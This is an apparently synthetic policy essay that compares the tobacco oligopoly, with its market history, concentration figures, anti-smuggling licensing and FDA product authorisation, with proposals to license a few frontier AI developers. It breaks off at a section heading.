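# Tobacco's Concentrated Market and the Case for Licensing a Few Frontier AI Developers

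## What is being compared, and what would a licence do?

A proposal to license frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers would require companies to get permission from a public authority before building or releasing the most capable models. Part of the proposal's appeal is that only a handful of companies build such models, and a regulator can keep track of ten firms more easily than ten thousand. Tobacco is an older industry that is also concentrated, with a few companies making most of the world's cigarettes. Governments have tried to control them through licences, product approvals, a negotiated settlement and state ownership. The results of those attempts provide limited evidence about what licences might do for AI.

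Cigarettes are cheap and uniform. They deliver addictive nicotine in smoke that causes lung cancer, heart disease and many other diseases. Mergers and the sale of state-owned factories left five companies leading the world market. Four of them, Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and Imperial Brands, sell in many countries and are known as transnational tobacco companies. The fifth, the China National Tobacco Corporation, belongs to the Chinese state and sells mostly in China.

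An AI model starts out as a structure of random numbers. According to Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a developer then secures thousands of specialised chips, runs huge amounts of data through the model until it can write software or pass the bar exam, and puts it into use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave examples from eight companies, including the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The American companies now ask for rules themselves. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of the five most vocal: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026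 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, the three agree on independent testing and a US-led body but disagree about the US government's role.

Both markets are what economists call oligopolies, in which a few firms sell most of the output and each reacts to what the others do. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply the term to AI and find concentration at several layers of the supply chain. A state monopoly, such as China's tobacco company, is a producer or seller that the state owns and the law protects from competitors. AI has no close counterpart, though *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar proposal for a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would receive the most advanced chips first. Private developers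 would lack the chips to work at the frontier, though no law would ban them from it, and the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Unlike "cigarette maker", the label is relative, so a company that stops improving its models will stop being a frontier developer as others advance. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, copy and run. Meta's Llama models are examples. Once the parameters are published, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies.

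### Three things called a licence

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it. People who argue about AI licensing often mean licences for different things, and the difference matters because each licence would apply at a different point.

An entity licence attaches to a company and covers how it works. Banks hold this kind of licence. The supervisor checks that a bank has enough capital, competent managers and sound controls, and can close one that fails these checks, but it does not approve each loan. The attraction for AI is that the regulator need not predict what next year's models will look like. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), which draws its lessons from American telecommunications law, rests on a similar idea, that technology changes too fast for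 policymakers to specify, so oversight should focus on how its owners behave.

Premarket authorisation is official approval that each product needs before anyone may sell or release it. The manufacturer of a new medicine, for example, runs trials and cannot sell the medicine until an agency has reviewed the results and approved it. In *An FDA for AI?* (the FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration), Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. They define it as a required minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends on them, and they warn that a simple copy of the system for medicines would suit frontier AI badly. One difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the named disease against which a medicine is tested.

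An activity permit covers one operation, such as building a particular house. In AI, the operation would usually be a training run above a certain size. Such a permit comes early enough to prevent a dangerous model from being created, but the regulator has to decide before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

Smith shows how the kinds could combine. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need permission to train there and separate permission to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, a single licence could come first and set conditions for every later stage, or a release licence could include requirements for how the developer trained the model. Smith objects to regulating release alone because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre during training. Tobacco has no real equivalent,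 since cigarettes do no harm before they are lit.

A government can also get much of the effect of licensing without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, describes the Trump administration's control over the release of new models as the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. This practice, in which firms wait for official consent that no law requires, is called de facto licensing.

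### The argument under test

The case for governing a few dominant firms through licences rests on five premises.

1. Few firms can make the product. What bears on this is a count of producers over time, the cost of entry and the fate of newcomers. The Carnegie figures favour the premise. On the other side, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* includes the rental arithmetic for one training run: 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour each. That works out at roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million, far below the cost of a frontier system. How much the figure matters depends on how far behind the frontier the danger begins.

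2. Few firms are easier to watch. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports this with the converse: if many more companies could reach the frontier, monitoring would cost more and risks could escape coverage. The historical evidence to look for is whether regulators of concentrated industries learned what the firms knew. Tobacco is discouraging here, because a small group of cigarette makers kept damaging research to themselves for decades.

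3. A licence that firms cannot do without gives the regulator leverage. The useful evidence is whether any regulator has refused, suspended or withdrawn a major firm's licence, and whether firms changed their conduct under the threat. If too many jobs, too much tax revenue or a military programme depends on the holder, the threat may be empty.

4. Outsiders cannot supply a substitute. For cigarettes this is a question about smuggling and illegal factories. For AI it is about open-weight models and foreign developers, and about how many months they need to match what a licensed company sells. The legal makers can be few while the unlicensed supply is large, so a market-share table does not settle it.

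5. The regulator stays independent. Regulatory capture is the situation in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Signs of it include officials who leave for jobs in the industry, rules that the industry drafted, and requirements that weigh more heavily on small rivals than on the firms already in place.

If all five premises hold, a government can steer a whole industry by writing conditions into a few licences. Requiring all five is demanding, because if they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about one in three.

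These premises affect one another, though, sometimes in awkward ways. An expensive licence keeps newcomers out, so the industry stays small enough to watch, but the firms inside it grow richer and have more to spend on influencing the regulator. This protection of established firms is called entrenchment. Smith, who thinks licensing may be an effective option, warns that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) goes further and rejects licensing as impractical and anti-competitive. State ownership does not solve the problem. It gives the government direct control in place of the leverage of a licence, but it also makes the regulator and the seller parts of the same government.

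### How tobacco has figured in AI policy

The most prominent use of tobacco in AI policy is in the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill, and it appeared in June 2025. Its historical cases are the early internet, consumer products and the energy industry, with tobacco as the bad example among consumer products. Bommasani and colleagues recount that strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but cigarette companies stressed uncertainty in public even though their own research confirmed the harm. The first American regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the pack. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Much of what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in the 1998 settlement.

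Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco case to argue that policy should bring developers' internal assessments into view, because developers know the most about their models' risks. They say disclosure alone is not enough because companies can distort evidence that is already public, so outsiders also need to verify what developers claim. Their discussion of tobacco does not mention licensing. The closest they come is a general caution against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour incumbents.

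Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not mean to equate the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many American developers have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks. The lesson still applies, because a company that profits from a product and holds the best evidence about its dangers has a reason to keep quiet about them, whatever its founders intended.

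Other writers have used tobacco to study influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 mechanisms of capture, then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of them. Two annotators working separately chose identical labels for only 21 of the articles before they conferred, so the figure depends heavily on judgement, and the paper does not present it as a measure of how much capture occurs. Ysa compares the political strategies of tobacco companies with those of digital platforms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette executives called for more research into present harm, whereas AI executives dwell on future catastrophe, which he thinks draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

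None of these sources examines what happened when governments licensed cigarette companies, and nobody appears to have compared that directly with AI licensing. The closest is a passing remark in *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, which lists tobacco with alcohol, firearms and drugs among the black markets that it says should make Americans doubt a licensing agency. Advocates of an AI regulator have cited other precedents. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman cited the UN's nuclear agency, and the scholar Gary Marcus cited the Food and Drug Administration (TribLive, *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated*, 2023). *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) does compare AI with an oligopoly, the American car industry under Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, but concludes that AI needs more competitors.

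### How to judge the comparison

Scholars have studied the nuclear precedent far more than the tobacco one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the Cold War. Critics often object that general-purpose software is nothing like a bomb. Hatz replies that the strength of this objection depends on the analogy's purpose. Transferring a policy directly requires the two cases to be closely similar, but an analogy needs much less similarity to supply concepts, make a radical proposal thinkable or warn of a mistake. When the analogy serves as a warning, the differences may be what is instructive.

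One example in the review suggests judging a transfer by whether the two cases share a mechanism, rather than by how similar they look. Control of nuclear weapons depends partly on control of fissile material, a physical input that is hard to obtain. Advanced chips are also physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, so a regulator might control AI development by controlling who gets them. Examining the mechanism also shows two limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can do without the chips that trained it.

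By the same test, several similarities between the tobacco and AI industries have no bearing on licensing: both have a few rich companies, skilled lobbyists and critics who accuse them of hiding harm. A shop's licence to sell cigarettes is a more useful comparison. It can work because an inspector can send a teenager in to try to buy a pack, and because a shopkeeper who loses the licence also loses the income from selling cigarettes to adults. The threat of losing a licence might also deter frontier developers, since one that could no longer train or release models would have little business left. But a cheap and conclusive inspection would be harder to devise for AI. Smith says that the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy and that leading developers are still discovering new capabilities in models they have already released.

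Hatz also passes on a warning that nobody can rerun historical cases to see what a different policy would have done. This is less of a problem for tobacco than for the atomic bomb, because many governments have dealt with the same few companies, selling nearly the same product, under quite different rules, so their results can at least be compared. But such comparisons still measure success by a standard suited to tobacco. The harm of smoking adds up one smoker at a time, so a licence that covers nine-tenths of the cigarettes on sale achieves most of its purpose. If a single unlicensed AI model could enable a catastrophe, the same coverage might achieve very little.

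## How did five companies come to dominate tobacco?

The cigarette industry became concentrated almost as soon as machines could make cigarettes. Workers rolled them by hand until 1881, when James Bonsack announced a machine that did the job far more cheaply. According to *Economic Approaches*, a chapter of a 2000 US Surgeon General's report, the manufacturer James Buchanan Duke installed Bonsack's machines in 1884 under long-term contracts that gave him a lower price than other producers got. He could undercut them and still earn high profits. His family bought several competitors, and by 1889 their group had more than 90% of the American cigarette market. By 1901 their American Tobacco Company dominated every American tobacco market except cigars, and it sold cigarettes around the world.

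### The trust and its fragments

In 1911 the Supreme Court dissolved American Tobacco under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The breakup created four large cigarette makers: a new American Tobacco, Liggett & Myers, Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds. The company also had to give up its foreign holdings in Imperial Tobacco and British-American Tobacco (BAT), which became two of the five companies that dominate today.

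The break-up replaced a monopoly with an oligopoly. Two years later, three of the successors sold over 91% of American cigarettes. The fourth, Reynolds, left the break-up with no cigarette production, but it developed a new blend, concentrated its promotion on the Camel brand, and had 41.6% of the market by 1925. The court's decision therefore allowed the leading firm to change, but a few companies still dominated the market.

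The Justice Department tried again in 1941, charging the big producers with conspiring to restrain trade. The firms had raised their prices almost simultaneously, sometimes while their labour costs were falling. In 1946 the Supreme Court accepted this as evidence of tacit collusion and upheld their conviction. Some economists have objected that little evidence showed the firms had jointly restricted output. The fines of up to $250,000 were small compared with the firms' profits, and the structure of the industry hardly changed.

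The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration more fully than a count of firms. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The index values below come from the company shares that the Surgeon General lists.

| Year | Largest US cigarette firm | Its share | Share of all listed firms | HHI (approximate) |
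|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | American Tobacco | 35.3% | 91.7% | 2,900 |
| 1925 | R.J. Reynolds | 41.6% | 91.8% | 2,890 |
| 1940 | American Tobacco | 29.5% | 94.6% | 1,950 |
| 1970 | R.J. Reynolds | 31.8% | 100.0% | 2,070 |
| 1996 | Philip Morris | 47.8% | 99.9% | 3,260 |

No more than six firms made nearly all American cigarettes throughout the period, but the index of market concentration fell by a third and then rose to a new high. Most of the later rise came from the growth of Philip Morris, which had only 8.5% of the market in 1955. As evidence about lung cancer spread in the 1950s and 1960s, Philip Morris and Reynolds were more successful than most of their rivals at selling filtered and then low-tar cigarettes, which smokers believed were safer. The bad news about smoking led customers to switch between established companies, and no outsider gained much.

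### Open markets and large mergers

In much of the rest of the world, state companies made the cigarettes. *Trends in cigarette demand and supply in Africa* (Vellios, Ross and Perucic, 2018) attributes the growing concentration of the world market to lower trade barriers, foreign investment, the privatisation of state companies and a wave of mergers. Japan turned its state monopoly into a company, Japan Tobacco, in 1985 and kept a large shareholding. The US government then used the threat of trade sanctions to open the Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean markets to American cigarettes. Thailand kept its import ban until 1990, when a panel convened under international trade rules decided against it.

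The Thailand Tobacco Monopoly, which had held exclusive rights for about 60 years, then lost ground quickly. *A multi-country analysis of transnational tobacco companies' market share* (Rajani, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Philip Morris went from nothing in 1991 to 50% of the market in 2019, while the monopoly fell to 43%. The paper describes aggressive product placement, political influence and efforts to counter the country's advertising bans. Taiwan's state company also lost share as Japan Tobacco and BAT gained it.

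Elsewhere governments sold the factories themselves. The transnational companies bought many of the former state plants in eastern Europe after 1989, and BAT later acquired the Italian and Turkish state cigarette businesses. France and Spain privatised theirs, which merged in 1999 to form Altadis. From then on the big companies grew mainly by buying each other:

- In 1999 BAT merged with Rothmans, and Japan Tobacco paid nearly $8 billion for the international business of R.J. Reynolds.
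- In 2002 Imperial bought control of Reemtsma, a German company.
- In 2007 Japan Tobacco bought Gallaher, a British company, for about £7.5 billion.
- In 2008 Imperial bought Altadis in a deal worth about €16 billion, and with it the former French and Spanish monopolies.

In 2008, Philip Morris split in two. Altria kept the American business and Philip Morris International took the rest, so different companies now own the Marlboro brand inside and outside the United States. The split is why Altria, the largest cigarette seller in the United States, is missing from the usual list of five.

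The Federal Trade Commission challenged the 1994 merger of American Tobacco with Brown & Williamson, BAT's American subsidiary, but the two companies still combined. In 2004 Brown & Williamson merged with Reynolds, which gave BAT a 42% stake in the new company. In July 2014 Reynolds agreed to buy Lorillard for $27.4 billion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Smoke Signals* (2014) reported that the combined company would have 42% of the American market, against about half for Altria. To head off antitrust objections, the deal included selling four brands, among them Winston and Kool, to Imperial for $7.1 billion, which would raise Imperial's American share from 3% to 10%.

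The three Wharton professors quoted in the article disagreed about how much this mattered. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, warned that two dominant firms could reach an understanding not to compete too hard. Mark Pauly, who works on health care, pointed out that if the only result was more expensive cigarettes, fewer people would smoke, and smokers would be "healthier if not wealthier". Lawrence Hrebiniak expected the government to object loudly and then allow the merger, which closed in 2015. Two years later BAT paid about $49 billion for the part of Reynolds it did not already own. That gave BAT the cigarette businesses, except for some brands, of three of the four companies that the Supreme Court had created by breaking up the trust in 1911.

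Another large deal may be coming. On 26 November 2026 Altria confirmed that it was considering a cash offer for Imperial Brands, formerly Imperial Tobacco. Hindustan Times' *Altria eyes $35 billion Imperial Brands takeover* (2026) reported that Japan Tobacco was weighing a bid too. Altria is also talking to another party about part of Imperial's operations, so Imperial's assets could be split up, according to Business Quarter's *Altria considers takeover of Imperial Brands* (2026). Altria has until 24 December to make a firm offer or walk away, according to Imperial Brands' *Statement re Possible Offer*.

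Altria might not want to keep everything because of how much a merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). When two firms with shares of *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. With the American shares from 2014, about 50% for Altria and 10% for Imperial after its purchase of the four brands, the rise would be 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market is presumed unlawful. The shares will have changed since 2014, but hardly by enough to bring the rise under 100 points.

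### Five companies in 90 countries

The best recent count of the whole market comes from Rajani and colleagues. They used annual sales figures for 90 countries from 2011 to 2020, supplied by the market research company Euromonitor, and measured each company's share by the number of cigarettes sold. When a company's share jumped by more than 20% within a year, they checked the jump against reports of takeovers. They found five such jumps and removed the one they could not explain.

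In 77 of the 90 countries, the largest seller was one of the five companies. Philip Morris International led in 38, BAT in 24, Japan Tobacco International in eight and Imperial in six, while the China National Tobacco Corporation led only in China. The leader's share ranged from about 22% in Iraq to as much as 100% in Ethiopia and Ecuador. The median was 50% in 2020, down from 51.5% in 2011. In both years, the five together made about 85 to 86% of the cigarettes counted. Vellios and colleagues put the figure at 85% for 2014.

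The Chinese company sold 52.0% of all the cigarettes counted in 2020, up 6.8 percentage points from 2011. Because the five companies' combined share barely moved, the four transnational companies' share must have dropped from about 40% to about 34%. Their average share across countries nevertheless rose, in rich and poorer countries alike, because that average gives a small country the same weight as a huge one.

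The data have several weaknesses, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. They cover two-thirds of the world's high-income countries but only 5% of the low-income ones. They leave out hand-rolled cigarettes, Indian bidis and Indonesian clove cigarettes, as well as companies that the five own only in part. Counting cigarettes instead of revenue probably understates the power of the transnational companies, whose brands tend to cost more. Euromonitor also began accepting money from Philip Morris International in 2019, which could have influenced the last two years of figures. These weaknesses probably don't overturn the finding that a few companies lead nearly everywhere, but they make small changes between 2011 and 2020 unreliable.

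A single HHI for the world summarizes these figures poorly because the Chinese company alone contributes 52² = 2,704 of roughly 3,040 points. Outside China, Philip Morris International had 27.7% of sales and BAT 21.4%. If the Chinese company sells almost entirely at home and has nearly all of that market, the rest of the world accounts for about 48% of cigarettes. The world shares are then 0.48 × 27.7 = 13.3% for Philip Morris International and 0.48 × 21.4 = 10.3% for BAT, which add about 177 and 106 points. Japan Tobacco International and Imperial together have about 10% of the world market, which adds roughly 50 points if they split it evenly. Small firms add very little.

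The world cigarette market scores well above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Nearly nine-tenths of that score comes from China's state tobacco company, which barely competes with the others because the Chinese state keeps its market closed. Without China, the same method gives about 1,450, which the guidelines would call only moderately concentrated.

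That figure also misleads, but in the opposite direction, because pooling separate markets makes them look more competitive than they are. Two countries of equal size, each with its own monopoly, would together score 5,000, although no smoker in either would have any choice of company. A smoker in Quito can choose only among the brands sold in Ecuador, where one company has practically the whole market. In half of the 90 countries, the largest firm has at least 50% of sales, which alone puts the national index at 2,500 or more.

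The national figure usually matters most to a regulator because licences, taxes and sales bans apply within a country. In a typical country, one company has about half the market and a few others have most of the rest. The world total is a better guide to the resources such a company can bring from abroad to fight a new law.

### Why rivals stayed small

Making cigarettes is not hard. When Vellios and colleagues listed 62 cigarette factories in 30 African countries in 2017, the four transnational companies owned 27 of them, state companies owned ten, and smaller manufacturers owned the other 25. Newcomers have struggled instead to sell enough cigarettes. Tobacco therefore doesn't fit the case for licensing a few dominant firms, which assumes that only a few can make the product.

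The Surgeon General reports that most industry analysts attribute this dominance mainly to brands. Decades of marketing had built a loyalty to established brands that a new producer could hardly overcome. Levy, Thirlway and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?*, add that the big American companies launched so many varieties that they left few gaps for rivals to fill. The companies also paid retailers fees to display their products, called slotting allowances, and so took up most of the limited shelf space. When a cheaper rival did gain customers, they could cut prices temporarily, as Philip Morris did with Marlboro in 1993.

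Scale also helped the large companies. BAT made Kenya a regional production base and closed its factories in several neighbouring countries. After it closed one in Uganda in 2006, the country's cigarette imports rose from 42 million in the year before the closure to about 2.2 billion in the year after, mostly from Kenya. A small local firm cannot spread its costs across several countries like this. A company that can move production is also harder for any one government to control. BAT warned that it would close its plant in Heidelberg, South Africa, if the government required plain packaging, a threat that a small local firm cannot make.

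Vaping is a useful comparison because it shared customers and many shops with cigarettes. Vaping devices are simple to make, and firms could have them made in China and advertise cheaply online. American regulation put few obstacles in their way before 2020. Levy and colleagues cite a count of 33 sellers in the American market in 2015. The start-up behind JUUL, a small vaping device, entered that year. The cigarette companies' share of vaping sales in conventional shops fell from 78% in September 2017 to 25% in July 2018. This casts some doubt on the importance of shelf space, since JUUL beat the cigarette companies in the shops where they pay for it. Weaker brand loyalty in such a new market may better explain the difference. Altria responded by buying a large stake in JUUL.

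Regulation can protect established cigarette makers. An advertising ban hurts a well-known brand less than an unknown one. Reynolds used heavy promotion to make Camel, a new brand, the market leader in about a decade, and it is hard to see how a newcomer could repeat this where cigarette advertising is illegal. Compliance costs also favor large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and laboratories over billions of cigarettes.

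A flat tax can make it harder for new brands to compete on price. Suppose an established brand costs $4 a pack before tax and a new brand costs $3, a discount of 25%. A flat tax of $4 a pack raises the prices to $8 and $7, which shrinks the discount to 12.5%. A tax set as a percentage of the price would leave the discount at 25%, so the design of a tax can affect competition as well as smoking.

A tax rise can also give a small group of firms a chance to raise prices together. The economist Jeffrey Harris, whose work the Surgeon General reviews, found that an 8-cent rise in the US federal tax in 1983 led to a 17-cent rise in the retail price. He argued that the announced date of the tax served as a signal, which let the firms raise prices together without an illegal agreement. Other researchers replied that prices had already been rising and that he attributed too much of the increase to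 the tax. A later study of all the states from 1960 to 1990 found that each extra cent of state tax added 1.11 cents to the price, a much smaller effect. It also found that companies lowered prices in states with stronger antismoking laws, which partly offset the laws' effect.

Regulation cannot have created the American oligopoly, because three firms already had over 91% of sales in 1913, half a century before the first warning appeared on a pack. Regulation may have made the group harder to break into afterwards. But even the 1998 settlement between the states and the largest cigarette makers, which critics accused of hurting small competitors, brought "no evident shift in industry concentration", according to Viscusi and Hersch.

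The five dominant firms are therefore four transnational companies and a national monopoly that sells more cigarettes than those four combined. Within a given country, one of the transnationals is often far ahead of the others.

No regulator designed this market or decided that it should have five main companies. American courts broke up a monopoly, which left an oligopoly. Other governments sold their tobacco companies or opened their markets to foreign ones, usually for revenue or trade, and competition authorities then considered each merger separately. Wood, Gallasch and colleagues (2025), in *Time for a paradigm shift?*, argue that these authorities largely tolerated growing concentration in harmful industries because most of them judge a merger by its likely effect on prices and output. By that standard, a deal that makes cigarettes cheaper and more plentiful is good for consumers.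 Health ministries wanted the opposite, but had to deal with the companies that resulted.

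## What have licences and product approvals done in tobacco?

Governments license both tobacco businesses and tobacco products. A treaty against smuggling requires anyone who makes, imports or exports cigarettes to have a licence, and American law requires each new tobacco product to be authorised before it is sold. Roughly a tenth of the world's cigarettes are illicit, while about 70% of what Americans spend on e-cigarettes in convenience and grocery stores goes to products that the government has not authorised.

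### The manufacturers' part in smuggling

In many countries most of the price of a pack of cigarettes is tax, so smugglers can undercut shops and still make a good profit. In the usual method in the 1990s, a manufacturer legally sold untaxed cigarettes for export, and traders diverted them before they reached the country named on the paperwork. In the mid-1990s, about a third of recorded cigarette exports never appeared in any other country's import figures.

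The manufacturer earned its factory price whether or not its cigarettes were smuggled, and it could also gain from the smuggling. Cheap cigarettes kept customers who might otherwise have quit, and smugglers carried foreign brands into countries that kept out legal imports. The industry could also cite smuggling as a reason to cut tobacco taxes. Canada cut its taxes in 1994, after makers there had shipped huge numbers of untaxed cigarettes to the United States and smugglers had brought them back. Imperial Tobacco Canada, a BAT subsidiary, and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to an excise offence in 2008, and Japan Tobacco's Canadian subsidiary followed in 2010. These three companies and R.J. Reynolds agreed to pay about C$1.7 billion in fines and civil settlements.

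The European Community sued Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds in an American court in 2000, accusing them of supplying the smuggling trade. The companies denied it, and judges dismissed the claims for lost taxes because American courts do not collect other countries' taxes. Even so, all four transnational tobacco companies eventually signed agreements with the European Union, without admitting wrongdoing.

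| Company | Year signed | Promised payments | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris International | 2004 | $1.25 billion | 12 years |
| Japan Tobacco | 2007 | $400 million | 15 years |
| BAT | 2010 | $200 million | 20 years |
| Imperial | 2010 | $300 million | 20 years |

The companies promised to vet their customers, to supply each market with no more cigarettes than its smokers were likely to buy, and to mark their products so that investigators could trace them. If customs officers seized a large consignment of a company's genuine cigarettes, the company also had to pay the tax the smugglers had evaded, which gave it a reason to care where its cigarettes went after the first sale.

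The fixed payments averaged about $155 million a year while all four agreements were in force, which was small compared with the more than €10 billion that EU officials estimated was lost each year to illicit tobacco. The companies' conduct still seems to have changed. In 2016 the European Commission reported that seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes had fallen by about 85% between 2006 and 2014. Critics objected that the company itself examined the seized packs to decide which were genuine, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

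Smuggling did not fall nearly as much, because other suppliers filled the gap. Some ran illegal factories, and others made "cheap whites", brands produced legally in one country mainly for smugglers to sell in another. Their makers had signed no agreement and had no famous brand to protect. The Commission let the Philip Morris agreement lapse in July 2016, partly because it no longer addressed the main source of supply.

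### A treaty that licenses the supply chain

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products turned similar terms into legal duties for every supplier. It belongs to the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), the World Health Organization treaty that sets common tobacco control measures. Negotiators adopted the protocol in 2012, and it came into force in September 2018.

Countries that join must require a licence or an equivalent approval to make, import or export tobacco products or cigarette machinery. They must also try to license wholesalers, hauliers, warehouses, shops and commercial growers where they consider it appropriate. An official authority issues the licences and can suspend or cancel them.

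The licences work together with a tracing system. Each pack carries a unique, permanent code linked to a record of where and when it was made, who first bought it and where that buyer was supposed to sell it. If Spanish police find a van full of cigarettes meant for Senegal, investigators can use the codes to identify the first buyer and ask the manufacturer why it kept supplying him. If the packs have no codes, or thousands share one code, the police should probably look for an illegal factory instead. The protocol forbids governments to hand their tracing duties to the tobacco industry, which had promoted a coding system that Philip Morris developed.

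The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties to the protocol as of mid-2026, including the European Union. That is well under half of the FCTC's membership. China signed in 2013 but has not ratified, and the United States has not signed. Because China's state company is outside it, the protocol does not cover most of the world's cigarettes, though China licenses its tobacco industry under domestic law.

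Parties have adopted the licences more fully than the rest of the system. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) summarises reports from 46 of the 69 parties that owed one. Of those 46, 80% require a licence to manufacture cigarettes and 89% require one to import them. About three-quarters have an authority that can suspend or cancel a manufacturer's licence, but the summary does not include how often this has happened.

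The tracing system lags behind. The protocol's deadline for unique codes on cigarette packs passed in September 2023. Two years later, 70% of the reporting parties put markings on packs, and 91% of those used a unique code for each pack. About 29 countries therefore used unique codes, or 42% of the 69 that should have reported. Only a third of the reporting parties require licensed firms to match their supplies to demand in the intended market, a requirement the EU had already got the companies to accept.

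Cooperation between countries is weaker still. About 41% had shared enforcement information with other governments, and 22% had given legal assistance in a criminal case. Half of those with a free trade zone let companies make or trade tobacco there. Ecuador, Gabon and Kenya named interference by the tobacco industry as an obstacle. *MOP4 at a glance* (2025), from GATC, a campaign group that supports the treaty, describes "major gaps" in implementation.

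These reports are governments' accounts of their own laws, so they cannot show how much smuggling the protocol has prevented. Britain offers some evidence about outcomes, though from before the protocol came into force. Its tax authority estimated that smugglers supplied about a fifth of the country's cigarettes in 2000 and about a tenth in 2012, although taxes had risen. Britain had threatened manufacturers with fines of up to £5 million if they helped smugglers, but it had also hired more customs officers and bought scanners, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from controls on the manufacturers.

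Estimates of the illicit share today depend partly on who pays for them. Independent researchers have often found industry-funded figures too high, and tobacco companies have an interest in high figures because they use them to argue against tax rises. KPMG, a consultancy working for Philip Morris International, estimated that 9.2% of cigarettes smoked in the EU in 2024 were illicit. EnviroNews Nigeria's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* reports a global share of about 11% and $47.4 billion a year in lost tax, which it attributes to "independent estimates" without naming a funder. On either estimate, about nine in ten cigarettes are legal.

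Not all large companies have reformed. Nigeria told the treaty secretariat that its investigation of BAT's Nigerian business had found evidence of illicit trade and obstruction of justice. Its competition authority announced a penalty of $110 million in 2023. The authority could collect the penalty because BAT had a factory, bank accounts and a large market in Nigeria. The owner of a cheap-white brand may have none of these in the countries where smugglers sell the cigarettes.

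### Routes to the American market

The United States regulates the product as well as the seller. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. What a manufacturer has to prove depends mainly on when its product first went on sale:

- A product that was on the American market on 15 February 2007 needs no authorisation. FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* calls these "pre-existing" products.
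- A later product can qualify as "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Its maker has to show that it has the same characteristics, or that any differences do not raise different questions of public health.
- Any other new product needs a premarket tobacco product application, and its maker has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

The last test covers the whole population, including people who have never smoked. The FDA has to estimate how many current users would quit because of the product and how many non-users would take it up, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh one group against the other. Suppose a new e-cigarette would lead 10,000 smokers to switch and 4,000 teenagers to start. Whether this would benefit public health overall would depend on how much less harmful vaping is than smoking, how many of the teenagers would have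 smoked anyway and how many would go on to cigarettes.

Existing cigarettes never had to face this test. The Marlboros on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, and their maker could introduce variants by comparing them with cigarettes already sold. Some products fail this comparison. In April 2026, the FDA ruled that 28 cigarette products were not substantially equivalent, according to its *CTP Newsroom*. But the FDA still judges these new cigarettes by how dangerous the old ones were.

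Congress had practical reasons for this. More than 40 million American adults smoked, and refusing to permit any cigarettes would have amounted to prohibition. The Act expressly prevents the FDA from banning all cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero. E-cigarettes had barely reached the American market by the cut-off date, so there was no older product for them to resemble. When the FDA extended its authority to them in 2016, nearly every one became a new product that had to show a public health benefit.

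As a result, the most dangerous product has the easiest route to market. Between October 2019 and September 2024, the FDA received applications under the public health test for six cigarette products and about 26.6 million e-cigarette products. It authorised two of the cigarettes, both with very little nicotine.

### Why Philip Morris wanted the law

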